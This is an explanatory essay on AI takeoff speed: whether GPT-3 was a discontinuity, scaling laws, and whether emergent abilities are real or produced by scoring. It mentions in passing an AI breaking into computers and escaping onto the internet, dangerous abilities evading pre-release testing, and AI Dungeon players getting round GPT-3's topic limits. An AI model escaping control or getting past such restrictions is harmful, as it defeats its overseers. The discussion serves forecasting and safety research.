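A year before Barnett posted his chart, readers on LessWrong argued over whether to call GPT-3 a discontinuity. They were responding to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which looks at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including many that nobody had suspected of sudden progress. Twelve seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Assuming that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, the post estimates a roughly 10% chance that a given technology will have a large and robust one. It raises the estimate to 30% for AI, perhaps partly because "GPT-3 was maybe a discontinuity for language models".

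One reader objected that, judged by perplexity, GPT-3 was "an almost central example of continuous progress". OpenAI had found a scaling law and tested whether it would continue to hold, and it did. Another reader answered that the relevant measures were how far GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity on large collections of internet text and how long the training had taken in actual time, and that the scaling law and OpenAI's beliefs were irrelevant.

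The second reader has the better case on the definition. AI Impacts compares each record with earlier records by date, and a developer can foresee a jump that surprises everyone else. The objector admitted not knowing the exact numbers, but gave a different reason for calling GPT-3 continuous. They argued that if a laboratory gets better results by following a known scaling law and spending more, any jump is in investment rather than technology.

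Under the 2020 compute law, as long as the method stays the same, the loss can drop suddenly only if somebody suddenly uses much more compute. The likelihood of a jump then depends on budgets, which outsiders can estimate more easily than the chance of a discovery.

A third participant pointed out that several of the jumps AI Impacts found had also come from sudden investment, and asked whether anyone had checked that no major power was secretly running a Manhattan Project for AI. The reply was that the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, while a secret project that had been running for five years might cost $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing a little more than tenfold a year, so even a project that size would put AI slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

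The calculation makes a huge surge in spending look unlikely, but it also shows how insensitive AI Impacts' threshold is in such a fast-moving field. Under the compute law, 10,000 times the compute would lower the loss by about 37%, which would not count as even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. A minimum of ten years' progress is sensible for bridges and ships, but in a takeoff that might last months, a lead of one or two years over the trend could determine whether there is any warning. Gradualists can fairly say that GPT-3 was not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, but a jump of the same size could still be harmful later.

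Estimates of training compute suggest that GPT-3 was somewhat early on this measure too. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* gives 8.5 × 10^21 operations for RoBERTa Large, a language model from July 2019, and 6.7 × 10^22 for OpenAI Five, a program from December 2019 that plays the video game Dota 2. GPT-3 used 37 times as much compute as RoBERTa Large and nearly five times as much as OpenAI Five. If compute grows tenfold a year, GPT-3 was about eight months early relative to RoBERTa Large and two or three months early relative to OpenAI Five. On these figures, GPT-3 looks more unusual among language models than among AI systems in general, though the list covers systems trained on unusually many chips and may leave out other large runs.

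Comparison by date is the most relevant to takeoff speed, because people have to react in calendar time. The argument about spending doesn't change how much earlier GPT-3 arrived, but it helps in judging how likely another such jump is, especially whether a rival could see it coming or match it.

### Other measures of progress

The participant who asked about a secret project also objected to relying on perplexity alone, arguing that a jump in any ability that could shift the balance of power would matter. GPT-3 might, in this participant's view, have been a discontinuity in common sense or in writing code without being one in perplexity. But the participant thought GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in those abilities either, because it seemed to continue the trend of the earlier GPT models.

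Model size gives the strongest case for a jump. Microsoft's Turing NLG, the largest language model before GPT-3, had 17 billion parameters in February 2020, and GPT-3 had ten times as many about four months later. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, studied 237 notable systems and found that size had jumped by a factor of ten after 2020. Many later models had fewer than 20 billion parameters or more than 70 billion, but very few fell in between. One explanation they offer is that GPT-3 started the gap, because rivals then had to build something equally large to compete while everybody else stayed with cheaper models. Another is that training a model of more than 20 billion parameters requires different ways of dividing the work between chips, which makes intermediate sizes poor value.

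The table applies AI Impacts' method to the step from Turing NLG to GPT-3, using three growth rates that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

| Earlier trend | Time for size to double | How early GPT-3 was |
|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952 to 2018 | 39.7 months | 10.8 years |
| Systems below the gap, 2018 to 2022 | 8 months | 1.9 years |
| All systems, 2018 to 2022 | 4 months | 10 months |

Measured against the oldest trend, GPT-3 narrowly qualifies as a moderate discontinuity. But models had been growing much faster for two years by then, and AI Impacts normally adopts a faster trend once there are enough points to support it. The two later rates include models released after GPT-3, so nobody could have calculated them in 2020. Even so, a lead of ten months to two years fits well with Barnett's figure. Size is also a poor measure of progress, since DeepMind later showed GPT-3 was much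 too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

Task scores are closer to what people care about than other measures, but they are harder to convert into years of progress. Few-shot learning had hardly any earlier results to compare with GPT-3's, and AI Impacts doesn't calculate a jump for a point with fewer than two predecessors. Broad averages of scores look fairly regular when plotted against compute instead of date. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports that S-shaped curves fitted to two large sets of tasks could predict results over a tenfold increase in compute with an average error of 6 percentage points. Those predictions worked only once models had made some progress on the tasks, so they would have been of limited help in predicting GPT-3's new abilities from GPT-2.

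### From no revenue to some revenue

A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested looking at revenue. If GPT-3 was the first language model anyone managed to sell as a general service, a chart of revenue from such models would stay at zero for years and start rising shortly after GPT-3 appeared. Lower perplexity presumably contributed, since a model with GPT-2's score would have been hard to sell. But nobody could have used the perplexity trend to predict when sales would begin without knowing how low perplexity had to go.

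The reply was that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue at some point, including products nobody considers revolutionary, so this happens even when progress is smooth. It would be evidence against gradualism only if the first sale itself changed something important. The reply included a prediction that GPT-3's revenue would grow fairly smoothly from then on.

AI Impacts' formula gives no answer when revenue has been zero for years, because it divides by the earlier gain per year, which is also zero. Any first sale breaks that trend, whether it is for one dollar or a billion. Telling a small break from a large one requires comparing the first sales with the rest of the economy, or with what earlier and more limited language software earned.

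The person who had raised the example accepted that revenue would probably look continuous after the first sales, at least until something like a new competitor changed the trend. But they thought the most informative parts of any chart were where trends start and stop. They pointed to the economic value of horses, which would look mostly smooth over history, with new trends starting when people first tamed them, invented stirrups and brought them to America, and a decline starting with the car. Somebody who knew only the smooth stretches would understand little about why horses mattered or when they would stop mattering. The same person expected that AI would at some point become good at finding security flaws in the software of 2020, and that the change would look sudden even if scores on simpler problems had risen steadily beforehand.

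The reply is a good reason not to count GPT-3's first sales as evidence of a fast takeoff, since ordinary products start the same way. It is less reassuring about abilities that matter from the first time they work. A company's first dollar of revenue changes very little, but the first AI able to break into well-defended computers could do great damage before there is a second data point to show a trend.

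## Why smooth loss may not mean smooth ability

Barnett's perplexity chart started a long argument in the comments under the 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Even if GPT-3 was only a year or two early, some readers thought this said little about takeoff, because perplexity is not what anyone is worried about. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's loss falls predictably as developers add compute.
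2. What matters for takeoff is what a model can do, not its loss.
3. Nobody knows in advance which loss brings which ability.
4. A smooth loss curve therefore gives no assurance that abilities will arrive gradually.

Gwern and Yudkowsky argued for this conclusion, and Barnett and Christiano were its main critics.

### Questions a loss curve leaves open

Gwern made his case by imagining an interview with somebody who forecasts AI by extending the perplexity trend. The forecaster can say how much computing time it will take to improve a model by another 0.01 bits per character, but not how much money that improvement is worth. He also can't say at how many bits per character a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve Winograd schemas (sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to), whether few-shot learning should appear at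 100 million or 100 billion parameters, or which ability comes after programming.

Gwern thought no one could tell from Penn Treebank scores themselves that a model becomes useful at 0.80 bits per character, when it is largely useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95. People at OpenAI may have had faith in scaling, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters. He granted that perplexity could show when a model had reached human level, but the information would come too late.

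Barnett answered that his claim was narrower. He thought a competent observer extending trend lines in 2018 would have expected a model with about GPT-3's measured performance to arrive within a couple of years of when it did. He did not think anyone had predicted few-shot learning. But he said that failing to predict something counts against a theory only if its supporters were predicting something else, and he knew of nobody on Christiano's side who had called GPT-3's abilities unlikely.

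Edouard Harris, another participant, agreed about the record but thought the lack of predictions was informative. He argued that being able to predict a model's abilities from its size would be very valuable, both for safety and commercially, so if nobody had tried, the most likely reason was that it was too hard. Harris granted that OpenAI had made a loose prediction of this kind by betting heavily that scale would improve abilities in general.

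Another participant defended the curve by comparing it with the steady fall in the cost of transistors. Nobody could have used that chart to predict the transistor density at which the iPhone would appear, or when microcontrollers would get cheap enough to replace simple switches. But anyone who concluded from it that transistors would become absurdly cheap knew something important about the future. The same participant rejected Gwern's complaint that researchers had picked bits per character only after seeing that it worked. Predicting what a person would write next is close to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Bits per character extends that test to machines far too weak to pass it.

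The comparison is a good reason to expect lower loss to bring more large gains, but it doesn't help predict how quickly any one ability will arrive. The participant who made it expected the next jump to be as surprising as the last.

### A smooth total made of sudden gains

Gwern also had an explanation for how loss could be smooth while abilities were not. He suspected that the loss curve was the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, one for each separate thing a model learns, whose individual plateaus and breakthroughs average out. He had made a similar point about research methods replacing one another over the years.

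Michaud, Liu and colleagues later turned this idea into a formula in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that a model either has a given skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that frequency of use follows a power law.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every prediction depends on exactly one skill. The most common skill is needed in 1/2 of predictions, the next in 1/6, the next in 1/12, and skill number k in 1/(k(k + 1)), so the shares add up to 1. Lacking the right skill adds 8 bits to the loss on a prediction. A model with the n most common skills lacks the right one in 1/(n + 1) of predictions, so its avoidable loss averages 8/(n + 1) bits per prediction.

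| Skills learned | Avoidable loss (bits) | Has skill 100? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | No |
| 15 | 0.5 | No |
| 31 | 0.25 | No |
| 63 | 0.125 | No |
| 127 | 0.0625 | Yes |

The loss halves from each row to the next, which makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. Skill 100, which might be adding three-digit numbers, is absent in the second-to-last row and present in the last. Learning it lowers the loss by less than 0.001 bits, about 1% of what was left, which is too little to notice on the curve. A forecaster also couldn't tell from the formula whether skill 100 is addition or something else.

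More generally, if the share of skill k is proportional to k^−(α+1), the avoidable loss is proportional to n^−α. The example has α close to 1, but real curves are much flatter. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, so doubling the size lowers the loss by about 6%.

They first tested the idea on artificial data, training small networks on 500 subtasks that came up with very different frequencies. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, while the average loss fell along a power law.

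The evidence from the Pythia language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on single tokens as the models grew from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss fell at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions in real text draw on many skills, each of which helps a little.

The theory has had mixed results since. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for the number of training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses it to derive a scaling law for models trained repeatedly on the same text, reasoning that another pass over a text adds no new rare skills. But Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws in data without such a power law, so a smooth curve does not prove that sudden gains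 underlie it.

Gwern's account is therefore possible, and Michaud and colleagues built an example where it is true. Its implications for useful abilities depend on how skills combine. If each skill makes a task somewhat easier, performance on the task will rise gradually even though the model learns each skill suddenly. But if the task requires all the skills, performance can stay near zero until the model learns the last one.

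### The shell game

Yudkowsky said that Gwern's questions were part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He regarded them as potentially important breaks from trend, and he did not see how anyone could be a gradualist about them without knowing how they related to the smooth lines. He asked whether the argument was a kind of "shell game", in which a model's visible abilities make odd jumps, somebody points to a trend that stayed smooth, and everyone is then told to expect gradual progress in the abilities too. He wrote that even as the world ended, "maybe there'll be a bunch of smooth trendlines underneath it".

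Yudkowsky accepted that the smooth lines could in principle predict the jumps. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets would know where on the curve each ability appears, but nobody has done that. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had correctly forecast when a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second, a plausible estimate of the human brain's computing speed. Yudkowsky thought this forecast was still unconnected to when general AI would arrive. In a discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he suggested that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions, and that people picture the whole as one smooth function only out of ignorance. His example was the role of communication or culture in human history.

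Christiano called the shell-game charge "totally bogus". He said he was happy to make gradualist predictions about the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or scores on any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. Christiano also doubted that people relied on perplexity as much as Gwern suggested, since they usually extrapolate performance on the downstream tasks they care about. He thought the case for continued progress rested on all the graphs, for individual tasks as well as for loss.

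This answers the charge against Christiano himself, whose 2018 test is about world output and never mentions loss. The charge is fairer against anyone who concludes from the scaling law alone that takeoff will be slow.

Barnett objected that researchers had measured the link between perplexity and ability, and that the link often looked simple. He cited Google's chatbot Meena, which Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues had presented in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), four months before GPT-3. Paid raters judged whether each of a chatbot's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The chatbot's score was the average of the percentages of replies that met each criterion. A bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35%, because its replies often made sense but were never specific.

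Across versions of Meena, the score rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation. Adiwardana and colleagues had not expected this, because other automatic measures had agreed poorly with human judgement. The best version without extra filtering scored 72%, while humans scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lower perplexity might close the gap. Gwern had said that nobody could make forecasts of this sort.

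The result is weaker evidence against Gwern's account than it seems, because the Meena score averages hundreds of replies on many subjects. An average over many skills should be smooth even if the model gains each one suddenly. The result is good evidence that general conversational quality follows perplexity, but it can't rule out a jump in a single ability such as breaking into computers. Barnett accepted that there were exceptions to smooth improvement, perhaps including arithmetic, but expected them to be much harder to find than smooth cases.

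He also found it a bit suspicious that people reported jumps in something hard to measure when the easily measured quantity showed none. Harris answered that arithmetic is easy to measure and that GPT-3 had improved at it abruptly. One counterexample doesn't fully remove the suspicion, because people remember impressive demonstrations and seldom check how well earlier models did on the same task.

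Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the important milestones are often hard to define even afterwards. He thought it seemed important that GPT-3 had become useful without retraining, but one could hardly have bet on it. He asked whether Christiano, who seemed to have been less shocked than he was, could predict the milestones and headlines of the next five years. Barnett challenged Yudkowsky to name an ability that would jump before the end of the world, define it precisely and offer a bet. Yudkowsky answered only that he was slightly hopeful about another part of the thread, where he and Christiano were discussing AI that proves theorems.

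A person who doesn't know which ability will jump can still bet on how often jumps happen. Christiano proposed something like this, suggesting that he and Yudkowsky collect five surprising events, to each of which Yudkowsky might give a 20% chance and Christiano 5%. If the events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is about 33% on Yudkowsky's numbers and 77% on Christiano's, so that result would favour Christiano by a little more than two to one. Another participant expected at least two cases in 2022, and at least 100 by 2030, in which a model 100 times larger shows a disproportionate gain in ability. Yudkowsky and Christiano themselves ended up stating different odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

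### Lower loss without the abilities that matter

Gwern and Yudkowsky worried that a small fall in loss might bring a large gain in ability. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist raised the opposite possibility, that loss could keep falling for a long time without bringing the abilities people cared about.

The post breaks the case for reaching general intelligence by scaling into four claims. The first is that loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, and the second is that it may do so until only the inherent unpredictability of language remains. The third is that a model that good at predicting text would have a large share of all human abilities, since the text includes textbooks and arguments between leading economists. The fourth is that lower loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter. nostalgebraist accepts all but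 the fourth, because the important abilities might depend on a final reduction in loss that is too small to measure and out of reach of any realistic amount of compute.

People who believed the last claim usually pointed to GPT-3, which seemed much smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist thought the evidence for this was poor. A prompt tests both whether the model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the user wants, and larger models improve at both. The blogger janus had found that examples of French sentences with English translations helped GPT-3 largely by showing that the user wanted a translation. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in the prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on the task.

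nostalgebraist also had a reason to expect gradual abilities, based on how the loss works. Raising the probability of the correct word from 0.1 to 0.2 saves 1 bit, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 saves only 0.17 bits. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving where it is worst, and a growing model should become passable at nearly everything before it becomes excellent at anything. On this view, scale mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. When GPT-3 wrote a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, the headmaster died and later turned up alive in the hospital, and nostalgebraist expected GPT-4 to make such mistakes less often but not to stop. The main exception was arithmetic. An addendum mentions early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, where some tasks also seemed to improve suddenly.

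In a reply to the post, janus argued that better reliability can produce a sudden change in ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. nostalgebraist hadn't considered this argument before, but pointed out that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, and its quality improves smoothly. Part of the reason may be that one slightly odd word doesn't ruin a paragraph the way one wrong digit ruins a sum.

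janus also reported an experiment that is awkward for everyone who wants to infer abilities from loss. GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like programming documentation and gave no examples. The model and its loss were the same each time. An ability can therefore seem to appear overnight because somebody has found a better way to ask for it.

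nostalgebraist predicted that larger language models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. This was wrong. Later models solve long problems in mathematics and programming that were far beyond GPT-3. Their success doesn't fully settle the disputed claim, though, because developers did more than lower the loss. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, was already describing striking gains from letting models write out their reasoning and from training them on their own best answers, and he noted in 2025 that these gains had still not run out. It remains unclear how far lower loss would have taken language models without such methods.

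### What later models showed about loss and ability

Researchers have since measured the link between loss and ability on a much larger scale than the Meena study. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured each model's bits per character on recent text, which it was less likely to have seen in training. In each area, average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) examined programming in more detail and found a logarithmic relationship instead, which is still smooth.

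These findings support Barnett's guess that most measures of ability would follow perplexity closely. However, Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models that probably already had the abilities being tested, because results from weaker models were too noisy. Their line shows how an ability improves after it has appeared, while Gwern mostly asked when it would appear.

The evidence on that point is closer to Gwern's view. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, and then improves. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems among these tasks, but notes that the models covered a fairly narrow range of sizes.

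Once somebody has measured a threshold, a scaling law can give how much compute the next model should need to cross it. For an ability no model has shown yet, the threshold is a guess, and small errors matter because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Suppose a forecaster expects an ability at a loss of 1.8 and it appears at 2.0. Under the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, reaching 1.8 takes about eight times as much compute as reaching 2.0. If compute grows tenfold a year, the ability will arrive about eleven months earlier than forecast.

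Gwern's own forecasts illustrate the difficulty. In 2022 he predicted that fully trained models as large as Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM would show new abilities, but he couldn't say which. He did better on video and music, where he could see that existing methods worked and mainly needed more compute. He also expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by deliberately altered images, but in 2025 he described this as not yet proven. His successes came from following progress in each field, much as Christiano had recommended, rather than from predicting abilities from a loss curve.

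Most of the original argument therefore holds up. Loss is predictable over a moderate distance, and nobody in the exchange disputed that ability matters more. The claim that nobody knows which level of loss brings which ability was too sweeping, but it is still largely right about abilities that no model has shown. The conclusion follows, but it only removes a reason to expect gradual progress and gives no reason to expect a jump. Yudkowsky would need separate evidence that the dangerous abilities have sharp thresholds, just as a gradualist needs evidence from tasks or the economy.

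### Unpredicted and discontinuous

Participants in the exchange often confused two different properties. An ability is unpredicted if nobody said beforehand when it would appear, and discontinuous if it improves far faster than its own earlier trend. Gwern's questions show that many abilities were unpredicted, and he and Yudkowsky often wrote as if being unpredicted also made an ability discontinuous.

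Few-shot learning surprised most people, even though the average scores in the GPT-3 paper rose steadily across eight model sizes. Conversely, a secret surge in spending could cause a jump that only the developer foresaw.

Unpredicted abilities and discontinuous ones call for different precautions. If an ability is unpredicted but grows gradually, regular testing gives some warning, since testers might see one model succeed 5% of the time, the next 20%, and the next 60%. If the ability is discontinuous, testers may see no sign of it in the previous model.

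Harris pointed out that an ability can be gradual in one sense and sudden in another. Any S-curve looks smooth at a fine enough scale, but developers don't train a model at every point along it. Suppose success at a task rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute. A developer who doubles compute each time will train about three models during that rise. The second-largest model in the GPT-3 paper used about a fourteenth of GPT-3's compute, so the whole rise could fit between the two. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that a model can also go quickly from sometimes managing a dangerous task to managing it every time. Training and testing models of intermediate size would reveal some of these changes earlier, if the testers know which abilities to look for.

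A model's effects can also jump when its abilities do not. In 2022, Gwern expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's success pushed them into releasing such models. By his account, ChatGPT was a somewhat improved InstructGPT (a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions) with a more convenient web page. No one could have predicted from its loss or test scores how many people were about to start using it.

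## Sudden gains on single tasks, and whether the test creates them

In 2022, several research groups plotted scores on single tasks against model size to check whether abilities jump. They found dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while the largest did well. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University argued that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored.

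### The first measured jumps

GPT-3's arithmetic became the standard example of a sudden gain on a single task. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic revisited the scores in the GPT-3 paper. Versions of the model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80% right.

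DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing scores 25%. Versions under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google models that write short computer programs also improved suddenly. The share of their programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the models doubled in size, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

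These cases aren't equally convincing. The Google models already solved some problems before the jump, and a gain of 7 percentage points is small. DeepMind trained no version of Gopher between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger model used 43 times as much compute. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the rise was steep or gradual. GPT-3's addition is the clearest case because one model scored partway up the rise, though only one did.

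Ganguli and colleagues compared a model's performance on a single task to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict than the average for a season. They also pointed out that a model may have abilities nobody knows about, because it accepts any text and nobody can try every input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

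### How BIG-bench scored abruptness

A broader survey became possible in June 2022 with BIG-bench, a crowdsourced collection of more than 200 tasks. Its creators proposed two numbers, linearity and breakthroughness, to describe how a score changes with model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas:

linearity = R ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)

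breakthroughness = R ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. R is the best score minus the worst score, made negative if the smaller of the two models got the best score. The table shows the formulas applied to two invented tasks.

| Scores of six models, smallest first | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 | 5 | 5 |
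| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 80 | 2.5 | 40 |

A single huge step greatly increases the mean of the squares but hardly affects the median, so the second task gets low linearity and very high breakthroughness.

The result also depends on which models exist. Suppose a developer trained three more models, between the last two in size, and they scored 26, 44 and 62 on the second task. Breakthroughness would fall from 40 to about 6, although the original six models' scores would not change.

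### A catalogue of emergent abilities

Most later work uses the definition that Wei, Tay and colleagues gave in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In practice, they looked for tasks where scores stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose well above it.

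"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" presented eight cases of sudden gains from five families of models. One was on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Chinchilla also did no better than guessing. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, then scored well above chance without the design change that Brown and colleagues had suggested.

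Some methods also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved a model with 68 billion.

Two of the researchers also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by looking at the curves:

| How scores changed with size | Tasks |
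|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance, then a clear rise with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA | 25 |
| Near chance until a PaLM model | 42 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Other, such as noisy scores or scores that fell with size | 40 |

Abrupt tasks were slightly more common than smooth ones but made up only about a third of the total. No type of task stood out as especially abrupt. Arithmetic had a fairly low share of abrupt tasks, even though it had supplied the most famous example. The researchers acknowledged that the sorting was partly subjective. They listed a task about the periodic table as smooth, while others have cited the same task as a published case of emergence.

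The size at which an ability appeared also varied between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did not, even though both were larger and were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

### Steinhardt's argument from surprise

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had already drawn a lesson for safety from cases like these. His essay series *More Is Different for AI* takes its name from a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce something different in kind. For example, enough uranium packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction, while a little does nothing special. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), Steinhardt separates sharp changes, which he calls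 phase transitions, from gradual ones, such as people taking up specialised trades as a population grows. He uses "emergence" for both, a broader meaning than Wei and colleagues gave it a few months later.

Most machine learning researchers forecast by extending measured trends. Steinhardt argued that this method undermines itself, because one of those trends is that surprises are becoming more frequent. He gave four examples of surprises. Cheap storage made machine learning practical around 1995, and cheap computing did the same for deep neural networks around 2015. Few-shot learning followed in 2020. In 2021, researchers described "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, after perhaps a hundred times as many training steps, suddenly learns the general rule.

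He concluded that future systems would fail in ways that current ones do not, and that testing current models would not be enough to prepare for those failures. In a follow-up, *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), he proposed using thought experiments to anticipate them.

Steinhardt's list is weak evidence that surprises are becoming more frequent, because it has only four entries and, as he admitted, recent examples are easier to remember. He also thought that experimental findings often generalize surprisingly far. But his safety argument doesn't depend on surprises becoming more frequent. If even a few dangerous abilities are missing from today's models but appear in the next ones, people who test only today's models will miss them.

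### How marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) suggested instead that models improve steadily at producing each symbol of an answer, and that the usual ways of scoring answers make this improvement look like a sudden leap.

Their model starts from the loss. If the loss on each symbol falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p of getting a symbol right rises smoothly too. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L symbols and mistakes are independent, the chance of a mark is p multiplied by itself L times:

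score = p^L

The table shows the effect for an answer of ten symbols.

| Accuracy per symbol | Symbols right, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On the strict score, an improvement from 50% to 70% accuracy per symbol looks like almost nothing, while one from 80% to 95% looks like a breakthrough. This argument is close to the one janus had made about tasks with 100 steps. Schaeffer and colleagues added that the size of the test also matters, because a model with 50% accuracy per symbol gets only about one answer in a thousand right and will usually score exactly zero on a test with 100 questions.

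Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is often a single symbol. A model gets the mark if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the correct one goes from no mark to a full mark. The Brier score, which here squares the gap between that probability and 1, would improve only from 0.26 to 0.24.

That explains a jump on one question, but a test score averages many. The average will jump only if models start getting a large share of the questions right at about the same size. If some questions are easy and others hard, models should start getting them right at different sizes, and the average should rise gradually even with strict marking. So the threshold alone doesn't fully explain why whole multiple-choice tests looked abrupt.

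### What happened when researchers changed the marking

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, scores on longer answers stayed near zero and then jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then marked the same answers by edit distance, the number of symbols one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. The jump disappeared, and scores improved steadily with model size.

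They also made the test much larger while keeping the strict marking. All the models, including the smallest, now scored above chance. Strict scores fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as the formula implies.

These results are strong evidence that GPT-3's smaller versions had some arithmetic ability, but weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth throughout. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a curve through four points could miss sudden jumps between them. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false.

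"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looked beyond GPT-3. It examined 39 measures used in BIG-bench and found possible emergence under at most five. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a list compiled by Jason Wei were measured by either strict matching of the whole answer or multiple-choice marking. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks are marked in those two ways, because measures used on most tasks would probably account for most of the claimed abilities too. In a more direct test using LaMDA's published answers, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced multiple-choice marking with the Brier score on the same tasks.

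They also deliberately produced jumps in small networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of emergence. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt pictures, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures rebuilt to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that read handwritten digits also improved steadily, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting every digit in a set right.

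Some apparent jumps may be luck. About 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations, and a few will have odd curves by chance.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, an AI institute at his university, that bigger models perform better but there is no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. The paper is more careful, accepting that language models could have emergent abilities and arguing only that those already reported were probably a product of the analysis.

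Wei and colleagues had run similar checks in 2022 and got mixed results. On six BIG-bench tasks with abrupt gains, the loss on the correct answer improved with model size even while the ordinary score stayed near chance, which fits the Stanford explanation. But on three tasks where the model writes out an answer, performance rose sharply under every measure BIG-bench offered, including several that give partial credit. On one of these, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss also changed slope at the same model size. Both groups found progress in small models that the ordinary scores missed, but they disagreed about whether this explains every sudden gain.

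### When only a complete answer counts

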